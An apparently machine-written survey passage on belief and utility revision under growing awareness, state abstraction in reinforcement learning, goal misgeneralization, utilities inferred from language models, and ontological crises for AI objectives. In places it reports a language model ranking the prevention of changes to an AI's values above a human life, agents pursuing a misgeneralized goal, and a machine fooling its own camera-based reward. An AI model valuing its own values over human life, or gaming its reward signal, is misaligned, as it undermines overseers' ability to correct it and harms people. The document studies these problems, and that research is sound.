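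If all the old ratios must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The rule therefore can't apply to every pair of old propositions. Steele and Stefánsson propose applying it only when the discovery isn't evidence for one proposition over the other. With this restriction, you can keep the landlord and Bob equally likely while giving the other tenant a positive probability.

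In Mahtani's second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The restricted rule now gives the wrong answer. It keeps heads and the lion equally likely, so any probability you give to Stonehenge makes tails more likely than heads.

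| Old model | Reasonable new probabilities |
|---|---|
| Landlord 0.5, Bob (the only known tenant) 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Heads 0.5, lion (the only known tails) 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The two old models have the same structure and the same numbers, yet the new probabilities should differ. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can get both cases right. She thinks the difference lies in attitudes you already had towards possibilities you weren't consciously considering. Hearing that Bob had a flatmate would hardly surprise you if you had never visited him, but it would astonish you if you were a close friend who had often stayed there. These dispositions exist before you think of the flatmate, and Mahtani uses them to explain how your beliefs change when you do. She doesn't extend this explanation to radically new concepts,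 where a person may have no such dispositions.

Steele and Stefánsson object to the rule for a broader reason. A discovery can change how the old propositions bear on one another, so we can't clearly separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. Suppose the cinemagoer has always known that the cinema belongs to a language school for beginners. This seemed irrelevant to which film would be showing until she realised that some films are harder to follow than others. Now she expects an easy film, and if most of the easy films she knows are German, she should raise her probability for a German film relative to a French one.

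Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the rule covers only one step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising the set of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to the revised set, and argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first step. This seems right. If you decide that the old possibility "Bob, the tenant" survives as "Bob", the other tenant is an addition, and the rule gives the figures in the first row. If you decide that "lion, tails" survives as "tails", Stonehenge is part of a split, and the rule gives the second row. But you have to use what you know about flats and coins to decide how the old possibilities survive.

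de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism by treating all awareness growth as refinement. An agent can do this if it reserves some probability for "something else". For example, someone drawing balls from an urn might give red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When she draws a green ball, she splits the last quarter between green and colours she still hasn't seen, and red and blue keep their probabilities. This makes room for discoveries, but it doesn't determine how to split the reserve, or what to do if the discovery is relevant to red and blue.

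There may be no single correct rule for changing beliefs when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examined whether the usual arguments for conditionalisation also apply in this case. He found that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence support different rules for new possibilities.

### Doubtful models and interested informants

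Recent work covers cases where the agent doubts its old model, or where somebody else chooses what it becomes aware of. In Schipper's example, an agent is 99% confident that the probability of some proposition is 1/2 and 1% confident that it is 2/3. It acts on whichever hypothesis is most likely, so it uses 1/2. When it becomes aware of a new distinction, it can think of 100 ways to divide the 1/2 among the finer possibilities. It spreads its 99% evenly over them, so each gets 0.99%. It has only one way to divide the 2/3, which keeps the full 1%. That is now the most likely hypothesis, so the agent switches to 2/3, although it followed reverse Bayesianism at every step.

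Schipper's result depends on the agent picking one hypothesis. If the agent averaged over all of them, its probability would be about 0.502 both before and after the model gains detail. But the example shows that an agent that always uses its single best model may abandon that model merely because it has learned to describe the possibilities in more detail.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers an informant with something to gain, such as a contractor bidding for work from a company that doesn't know the contractor's costs. If the contractor mentions a source of expense that the company had never considered, the company should ask why, because a contractor with low costs might have had no reason to mention it. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the kinds of contractor that the company can't rule out after hearing the message.

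An agent may also expect to make discoveries. In a talk to the *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, Stefansson argues that there are hardly any general constraints on how to respond when awareness grows, but strict ones on how an agent may expect itself to respond. Carl respects such a constraint when he subtracts 3 from exotic plans, because this removes a change he could have predicted. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who is unsure which causal model is true and sometimes experiments to find out. In the basic version, she remains sure that the truth is among the models she is considering, even after surprises have repeatedly forced her to abandon earlier models. An extended version lets her suspect that her list is incomplete, but she can't simply move some probability to the missing models, because she doesn't know what they are.

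### Dietrich's three rules

Most of this work assumes that outcomes keep their utilities. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) lets the agent's outcomes change as well as its states. The agent moves between contexts, each with its own set of states, set of outcomes and preference ranking. Either set can be too coarse, as when an official deciding where to build a nuclear power station thinks of "a tsunami" without distinguishing the direction it might come from. Either set can be incomplete, as when the official doesn't think of tsunamis at all.

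Dietrich adapts Savage's postulates into six axioms. Some apply within each context, while others connect contexts. For example, if two acts have the same result whenever it doesn't rain, their ranking must not depend on whether the agent treats dry weather as one state or several. Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, but Dietrich's agent can have finitely many at any time, provided it can always add more, such as the results of dice rolls, without changing its other preferences. Dietrich also assumes that any set of outcomes the agent may have in mind can be paired with any set of states.

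He proves that the agent satisfies the six axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules from one context to the next:

1. The utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts change at most by a change of scale. If $u$ is the old utility and $u'$ the new one, then $u'=\alpha u+\beta$ for these outcomes, with $\alpha$ positive.
2. The probabilities of events that appear in both contexts all change by the same factor. This is reverse Bayesianism again.
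3. There are enough events, such as sequences of dice rolls, whose probabilities are the same in every context where the agent thinks of them. It must be possible to divide all the states into events of this kind that are as improbable as one likes.

The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of scale in each context. With only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

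A change of scale has no effect on choices, so the first rule might seem to imply that utilities never really change. That is true of any two contexts, since one can always rescale the second to match the first on the outcomes they share. But it may be impossible with three. Suppose someone thinks about different pairs of treats on three evenings:

| Evening | How much better one treat is than the other |
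|---|---|
| First | Steak over a burger: 1. A play over a film: 1. |
| Second | Steak over a burger: 1. Paris over Rome: 1. |
| Third | Paris over Rome: 1. A play over a film: 2. |

Any two evenings share only two treats, and the same one is better on both, so the first rule holds. But no single set of utilities fits all three evenings. The first two imply that the utility gap between the play and the film equals the gap between Paris and Rome, but on the third evening it is twice as large. This is why Dietrich says agents must in general revise utilities as well as probabilities. The problem can't arise if at least two outcomes stay the same in every context, because they fix a common scale. An agent that only adds outcomes can therefore keep the utilities of its old ones.

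### What the axioms leave open

Now suppose an agent splits an outcome. A collector assigns utility 0 to getting nothing, 3 to a book, 6 to a painting and 9.9 to a gem. She then discovers that some gems are natural and others synthetic, so she replaces "a gem" with "a natural gem" and "a synthetic gem". Her states stay the same, so by Dietrich's second rule her probabilities do too. By the first rule, the utilities of nothing, the book and the painting also stay the same, except that their scale may change, for example to 10, 16 and 22. She therefore ranks the acts that never give her a gem in the same order as before.

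The axioms don't determine the utilities of the two kinds of gem. Neither kind is an outcome in the old context, so the first rule doesn't apply to them. The collector could value a natural gem at 20 and a synthetic one at 30 and still satisfy all six axioms, even though she had valued "a gem" at 9.9. Dietrich calls this kind of mismatch a dynamic dominance violation.

To exclude it, Dietrich defines a stricter kind of agent, which he calls classical. For this agent, the utility of a coarse outcome is always an average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it covers, weighted by fixed probabilities. Savage and Jeffrey treat coarse outcomes this way, but in Dietrich's framework it is an additional condition. He suggests that a theorem of Bolker's might help derive the condition from stronger axioms, but doesn't attempt this. He also doubts that the condition is realistic, since an agent that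 could average over finer outcomes would seem to be aware of them already.

Dietrich's axioms similarly allow an agent's beliefs about an event to depend on how the event is described. For example, someone can consider "war" likely while considering it unlikely that either country will attack the other. Dietrich can rule this out with another axiom, which requires the agent to rank acts the same way however it describes them, but he considers that axiom questionable for an agent with limited awareness.

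### The gem equation

Even for a classical agent, the old utility doesn't determine the new ones. Suppose the collector learns that 99% of the gems she used to get were natural and 1% were synthetic. If a natural gem is worth $a$ and a synthetic one $b$, consistency with the old value requires

$$0.99a+0.01b=9.9$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Three of them are shown here:

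| Natural, synthetic | Gem from the usual supply | Certainly natural gem | Certainly synthetic gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 9.9, 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0, 990 | 9.9 | 0 | 990 |

As long as every gem comes from the usual supply, these three collectors make the same choices. But if a factory offers a synthetic gem for a painting worth 6, the first collector will refuse and the other two will accept. The third would give up almost anything she owns for it. Splitting an outcome into more parts makes the problem worse, because each extra part adds an unknown without adding an equation.

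Probabilities have a similar but milder problem. If an event with a probability of 0.2 splits in two, neither part can have a probability above 0.2, and observing how often each part occurs can eventually show how to divide the 0.2 between them. The original event's utility doesn't cap the utility of either part, and counting synthetic gems doesn't show how much utility one has.

One way to select a solution is to change as little as possible, which gives 9.9 for both kinds. But this principle treats every new distinction as unimportant. The homeowner with the certified roof would have to value a certificate at 8.5 whether or not the roof was sound, and a finer model was supposed to correct that mistake.

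The collector could instead require the new values to lie within the range of the old ones. If both must be between 0 and 10, the third solution is excluded, and a natural gem must be worth between about 9.90 and 10. But a synthetic gem could still be worth anything from 0 to 10. The old value therefore gives almost no information about the rare kind, synthetic gems, which is a serious limitation if the agent can now choose acts that make them common. The range is also hard to justify, since a discovery may be better or worse than anything the agent knew before.

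A second market would help if its mixture of gems was different. Suppose half the gems there were synthetic, and the collector had learned from experience to value a gem from that market at only 5. Then $0.5a+0.5b=5$, and the two equations together give $a=10$ and $b=0$. But if her old model assigned 9.9 to every gem, she would also have valued gems from the second market at 9.9. The same calculation would then give 9.9 for both kinds because her model was coarse, not because of any experience with synthetic gems.

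The gem equation also assumes that the old outcome covered both natural and synthetic gems. This is reasonable if the collector arrived at 9.9 by averaging her satisfaction with a hundred gems, one of which happened to be synthetic. But she may have arrived at it by imagining a natural gem. The old outcome "a gem" then corresponds to "a natural gem", worth 9.9, and the synthetic gem is an addition, like Bob's unknown flatmate, so the old value doesn't constrain its value.

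The most useful information would be why she valued gems. If she liked the way they sparkle, and synthetic gems sparkle just as much, both kinds are worth 9.9. If she wanted something that formed underground over millions of years, a synthetic gem may be worth nothing to her. Her dispositions could be evidence of her reasons, as in Mahtani's account of beliefs. If she would have been dismayed to learn that a gem in her collection came from a factory, she probably cared about its origin before she knew there was an alternative. But the utility of 9.9 doesn't record her reasons, and if Shafer is right that people construct their preferences as they go, she may not have had any that determine what a synthetic gem is worth to her.

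She could then form a new preference by considering synthetic gems directly, much as Karni and Vierø derive the probabilities of new events from preferences after the discovery. But an artificial agent whose only preferences come from an objective written in terms of "gems" has no basis for forming a new one, unless its designers have given it some other way to find out what they wanted.

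## AI agents that plan in learned, compressed world models

The collector could think about synthetic gems once she had noticed them, but an artificial agent that plans with a world model can consider only what the model represents. In many recent systems, the agent learns this model from experience, and in doing so learns which possibilities to treat as the same.

### Learning a model and practising in it

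Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, a series of such agents. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the third version, DreamerV3, trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

A game screen or camera image contains thousands of numbers. Dreamer compresses each image, together with a running summary of what came before, into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the model makes two estimates of each new latent state. One uses only the previous latent state and the agent's action, while the other also uses the new image. Training brings the first estimate closer to the second, so the model can later predict a sequence of latent states without images. Other parts of the model learn to reconstruct the image from the latent state, and to predict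 the reward and whether the episode will continue.

The agent then practises on imagined sequences. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a latent state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the score for each step of an imagined sequence:

$$V_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v(z_{t+1})+\lambda V_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $z_{t+1}$ the next latent state and $v$ the critic's estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the rest of the imagined sequence relative to the critic's estimate. Suppose the predicted reward is 1, the critic values the next latent state at 10, and the rest of the sequence scores 8. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the score is 1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8),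 or about 9.02. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high scores, and it acts in the real environment without further planning.

Every term in this formula is a prediction from a latent state. If two situations produce the same latent state, the agent must expect the same rewards and act the same way in both. Latent states therefore correspond to the cells in Savage's small world, except that training creates the partition. What helps an agent predict and decide depends on the task, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some models keep more detail than others according to what helps.

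### Which states an agent can safely merge

The theory of state abstraction is about when an agent can treat several states as one. It usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

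For example, a machine in a recycling plant sends each glass bottle down the left or right chute. A bottle may be clear or green, and whole or cracked, so there are four states. The machine's choice doesn't affect which bottle comes next. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for each bottle it sends down the correct chute, and they might define "correct" in two ways.

| Bottle | Right chute if sorting by colour | Right chute if saving bottles for reuse |
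|---|---|---|
| Clear, whole | Left | Left |
| Clear, cracked | Left | Right |
| Green, whole | Right | Left |
| Green, cracked | Right | Right |

If the machine sorts by colour, it can merge whole and cracked bottles without sorting any worse. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman grouped existing state-merging rules into five kinds, listed here from strictest to most permissive.

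| What merged states must have in common | What the merged model preserves |
|---|---|
| The reward for every action, and its probability of leading to each cell | One-step predictions about rewards and cells |
| The value of every action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | The worth of all those policies |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | How good each action is at best |
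| The best action and its value | What to do, and how much it is worth |
| The best action | What to do |

Two states that satisfy one rule also satisfy all the rules below it. Under the first four rules, the best policy in the merged model is also optimal in the original environment. This can fail under the last rule. Suppose opening a box is the best action in two rooms, but one box contains 10 and the other contains nothing. The last rule allows the agent to merge the rooms, and if they have equal weight, entering either one is worth 5 in the merged model. If the agent is offered 6 to stay outside, it will accept, although it could have entered the room with the 10.

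When the machine sorts by colour, treating whole and cracked bottles as the same satisfies even the strictest rule. Suppose the designers now want to save bottles for reuse. If 80% of the bottles of each colour are whole, a machine that can't tell whole bottles from cracked ones does best by sending everything left, which earns 0.8 per bottle instead of 1. Better planning can't help, because the machine's model doesn't represent cracks. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* studies how reusing an abstraction can save time on new problems, but this is safe only if the new problem doesn't depend on a distinction the abstraction dropped.

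An agent trained like Dreamer might still represent the cracks, because it also learns to reconstruct images. But it might miss thin cracks, which cover few pixels and so contribute little to the reconstruction error.

### The cost of merging states that are nearly alike

In practice, two states are rarely exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let an agent merge states if the optimal value of each action differs between them by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The reward for an action in a merged state is a weighted average of its rewards in the original states, and any weights will do. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most

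$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps. The errors from merging accumulate over time, so the merged model's estimate of an action's value can be off by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Choosing the action with the highest estimate can lose up to twice that much value, as in the earlier bound for a single decision. The agent may make such a mistake at every time step, which multiplies the bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

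The loss therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. This table uses a tolerance of 0.001.

| Discount factor | Highest possible total reward | Largest possible loss according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the last row, the bound is larger than the most any agent could lose, so it gives no guarantee. For an agent with that discount factor, the bound is informative only if the tolerance is below 0.0005.

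To apply this rule, the agent needs to know the optimal values, which means it has nearly solved the problem already. It could instead merge states with similar rewards and similar chances of leading to each cell, which it can check one step at a time. But the bound is then much weaker. If $|S|$ is the number of original states, it is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

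With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.001, this bound exceeds the highest possible total reward when there are six states. These are worst cases, and in experiments by Abel and colleagues, approximate merging simplified a variety of problems with limited losses. But the tolerance always refers to a particular reward, so whole and cracked bottles differ by 0 when the machine is rewarded for sorting by colour and by 1 when it is rewarded for saving bottles for reuse.

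### Wrong about the world but right for the task

An agent may not need accurate predictions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) compare models by the results they give when the agent uses them to calculate the expected reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of policy and function from those sets.

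Suppose an action leads to state A or state C with equal chances, and never to state B. The agent values A at 0, B at 5 and C at 10. A model that predicts B with certainty is always wrong about the next state, but it gives the correct average value of 5. Jones's convertible was similarly worth 8 to him on average but never actually brought him 8. If the agent then gets a second objective, on which A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 4, the correct average is 2, but the model gives 0.

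Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With four states and two actions, a model has 24 transition probabilities that can vary freely. If the model must be equivalent for two sufficiently different policies and four independent value functions, all 24 must take their true values.

They also show that training for accuracy can select the wrong model when the agent can't represent the true one. Suppose it can represent only these two:

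| Model | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| First candidate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Second candidate | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 |

The first candidate fits the observations far better, so an agent that maximises accuracy will choose it and then wrongly prefer an alternative worth 4.8. The second candidate's predictions are mostly wrong, but it ranks the two options correctly. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should therefore learn models suited to how it will use them, and that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly defines model error by its effect on planning instead of by the model's statistical fit.

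*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes such models' ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage. This is true while the task stays the same. But training a value-equivalent model to sort by colour does not encourage it to represent cracks, whereas training a model to predict images does, at least somewhat.

### When good predictions misrank actions

Even perfect predictions about cells may not be enough. If the reward depends on which state $s$ an action leads to, a coarse model with fixed weights $\omega$ and the true environment evaluate an action $a$ differently:

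$$\text{coarse: }\sum_c P(c\mid a)\sum_{s\in c}\omega(s)\,r(s)\qquad\text{true: }\sum_c P(c\mid a)\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid c,a)\,r(s)$$

The coarse model can get every $P(c\mid a)$ right and use the correct average reward for each cell in its data, and still misrank actions that lead to different mixtures of states within a cell. The homeowner with the certified roof made this mistake. A learning agent has the further problem that its own past behaviour determines how much each state counts towards a cell's average reward.

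Suppose a machine washes bottles for reuse. A bottle that looks clean scores 1 if it is sterile and −1 if it is contaminated, and a bottle that looks dirty scores 0. The machine's model has only two cells, "looks clean" and "looks dirty". In its data, nine out of ten clean-looking bottles came from a hot wash, so the average score for clean-looking bottles is 0.84.

| | Hot wash | Cold rinse |
|---|---|---|
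| Chance that the bottle looks clean | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of clean-looking bottles that are sterile | 100% | 20% |
| True value | 0.8 | −0.57 |
| Value in the coarse model | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The machine therefore switches to the cold rinse. As contaminated bottles accumulate in its data, the average worth of a clean-looking bottle falls. Once it drops below 0, the hot wash ranks higher because it produces fewer clean-looking bottles. The machine switches back, the average rises above 0, and the cold rinse ranks higher again. If the machine keeps all its data, both this average and its average reward settle near 0, although it could have earned 0.8 by always using the hot wash.

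An agent like Dreamer can avoid this if its latent state includes which wash it used. Training would encourage it to keep that information because the wash helps to predict the reward. But if the designers had simply defined the reward for a clean-looking bottle as 0.84, the data would contain no sign of a problem.

### Agents that pursue many goals

If each extra goal leaves fewer suitable models, an agent that can pursue enough goals should need an accurate model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

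An observer can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For example, he can set the goal of making an action produce a certain result either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The agent has to commit itself to one alternative, and its choice indicates which it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 30, he can find where the agent switches, much as the observer with the spinner found where the car buyer was indifferent. If the true probability is $P$, his estimate is off by at most

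$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, this error bound is about 0.07 for a probability of 0.5. For a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement and still not know that a rare event is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions doesn't need to know the probabilities.

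They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Unlike Savage's theorem, which attributes probabilities to an agent whether or not they are accurate, this theorem recovers the real probabilities from an agent that succeeds. It assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses environments that the agent can't observe completely.

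This is a reason to expect more capable agents to have finer world models, but only for distinctions that matter to their goals. The theorem takes the list of states as given, so if the only states are "clear bottle" and "green bottle", an agent can achieve every goal without representing cracks. The theorem also takes the goal as given, so we can't use it to find out which goal an agent has learned when nobody states one.

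### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and went to the end of the level anyway.

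In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, worth a reward of 10. The rewards were therefore compatible with any value for a coin in the middle of a level, or for an end without a coin. The collector had one equation for her two kinds of gem, but these agents had no information about either case on its own. Unlike the machine that couldn't represent cracks, they could see the coin on the screen, but they had no reason to care about it apart from its position.

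Slightly varying the training levels can provide that reason. The same researchers found that agents made the mistake less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and then trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%. That agent went for the coin wherever it was. This is encouraging, but designers can only vary features they have thought of.

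*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on levels with the coin always at the right, then continued to learn without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned the intended goal of getting the coin. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are different, but not which one its designers wanted, so a method of this kind needs a further assumption to choose the coin.

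### Utilities inferred from language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what large language models value by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak." They then fitted utilities to each model's answers, allowing for some random variation. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

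Each description is a coarse outcome that leaves out details affecting its value. A kayak is worth more near a river, for example, but the description doesn't mention a river. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the models value a coarse outcome as the probability-weighted average of the finer outcomes it includes. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly equal to the expected utility over the individual candidates. Savage and Jeffrey treat coarse outcomes this way, and the more capable models came closer to doing so. But the finer outcomes were also short descriptions, so the test covers only one step of refinement.

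The utilities also remained highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, changed the punctuation, rephrased the request or inserted unrelated programming text.

Changing the task had a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models choices among 50 outcomes in five contexts. The models either simply chose, or chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a human death in six of seven world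 regions when writing a school essay, two when writing a video script and none in the other contexts.

A context might change the details a model assumes about an outcome, as a riverside setting would for the kayak. It might also change what the model values or what it thinks the user expects. Trhlik and colleagues do not settle on an explanation, but under any of these, a utility measured in one context may be wrong in another.

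Added detail doesn't always change decisions. In six families of models, *Framing Matters* (2026) found that telling a story in value-laden terms reversed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did. Making the story more vivid reversed them almost no more often than paraphrasing.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, in which each statement had more of some desirable or undesirable feature than the one before, and had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held for all seven versions in only 59.5% of comparisons on average, although the models identified the better of two versions 97% of the time when shown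 both. The test is strict, since one small drop in how often a better version is chosen counts as a failure, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction. Still, a model's utility for one version of an outcome doesn't reliably predict how the model will compare a slightly different version with something else.

The format of the question can also create preferences. *Utility Engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries and got very different results depending on whether the models could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when asked about their values, and the models did so 48% to 100% of the time. Some utilities inferred from forced choices may therefore describe how a model breaks ties.

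A language model may not have a single set of utilities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found cycles in the choices of seven models that random variation around one ranking couldn't explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, although one ranking was enough for some models on some tasks. If a model has several rankings, its valuation of a refined outcome may depend on which one governs that answer.

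Even stable utilities that predict a model's choices between outcomes may not predict how well it will work to bring those outcomes about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the utilities of seven models and used them to predict 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that the best entry would bring about an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they could have improved their work.

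## Carrying an AI's objective over to a refined world model

Those experiments tested what language models preferred at one point in their development. An agent that keeps learning may replace the world model that its objective is defined in. The new model may split an old concept into several or contain nothing that matches it. The agent then has to work out what its objective means in the new terms.

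### The diamond machine

Writers on AI safety often illustrate the problem with a machine whose only objective is to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose its designers give it a model in which matter consists of indivisible atoms, some of them carbon. Each carbon atom in a diamond is bonded to four others, so the designers define the machine's utility as the number of carbon atoms bonded this way.

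The machine then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and adopts a model that contains only these particles. If it still looks for objects labelled "carbon atom", it finds none. Every act now has a utility of 0, so the machine has no reason to make diamonds or to do anything else.

The designers could repair this by telling the machine to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. But the new model also distinguishes carbon nuclei by their number of neutrons. Nearly all natural carbon has six or seven neutrons, and a tiny fraction has eight. A diamond made entirely of carbon with eight neutrons would be radioactive and would slowly turn into nitrogen. The designers wrote their definition for a model that couldn't represent this difference, so the fact that such a diamond fits the definition isn't evidence that they would want it.

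An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties in its world model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a change of ontology that leaves the agent's objective no longer well defined. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

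A designer can avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. If the diamond machine's utility depended on its camera images, it could get high utility by putting a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses an argument by Ring and Orseau that agents will deceive themselves in this way, and proposes to prevent it by defining utility on the agent's learned model of its environment. The objective then depends on the model again, so the agent needs a way to update the objective when the model changes.

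### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc represents each model as a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal whose probability depends on the new state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix $A$ contains the probability of each signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same actions and signals.

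The programmer has assigned a utility $U_0$ to every state of the old model. To carry it over, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states $o$ that it might correspond to:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

He requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, the map should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

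To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one in the opposite direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. With good maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. It can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, and this should come close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar signals. He therefore chooses the maps that minimise

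$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which generally gives matrices of the wrong size to multiply.)

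His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points and found several local optima. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the positions next to the ends with their old counterparts. It gave the new middle position about an even chance of corresponding to either of the old inner positions. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, which seems correct.

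With a different goal, the result is less clearly right. If the agent wanted to stand one step from the right end, the same map would assign a utility of 1 to the new position one step from that end and about 0.5 to the middle position. This is a reasonable guess, but it comes entirely from how the corridor works, and nobody has considered whether standing in the middle would be half as good.

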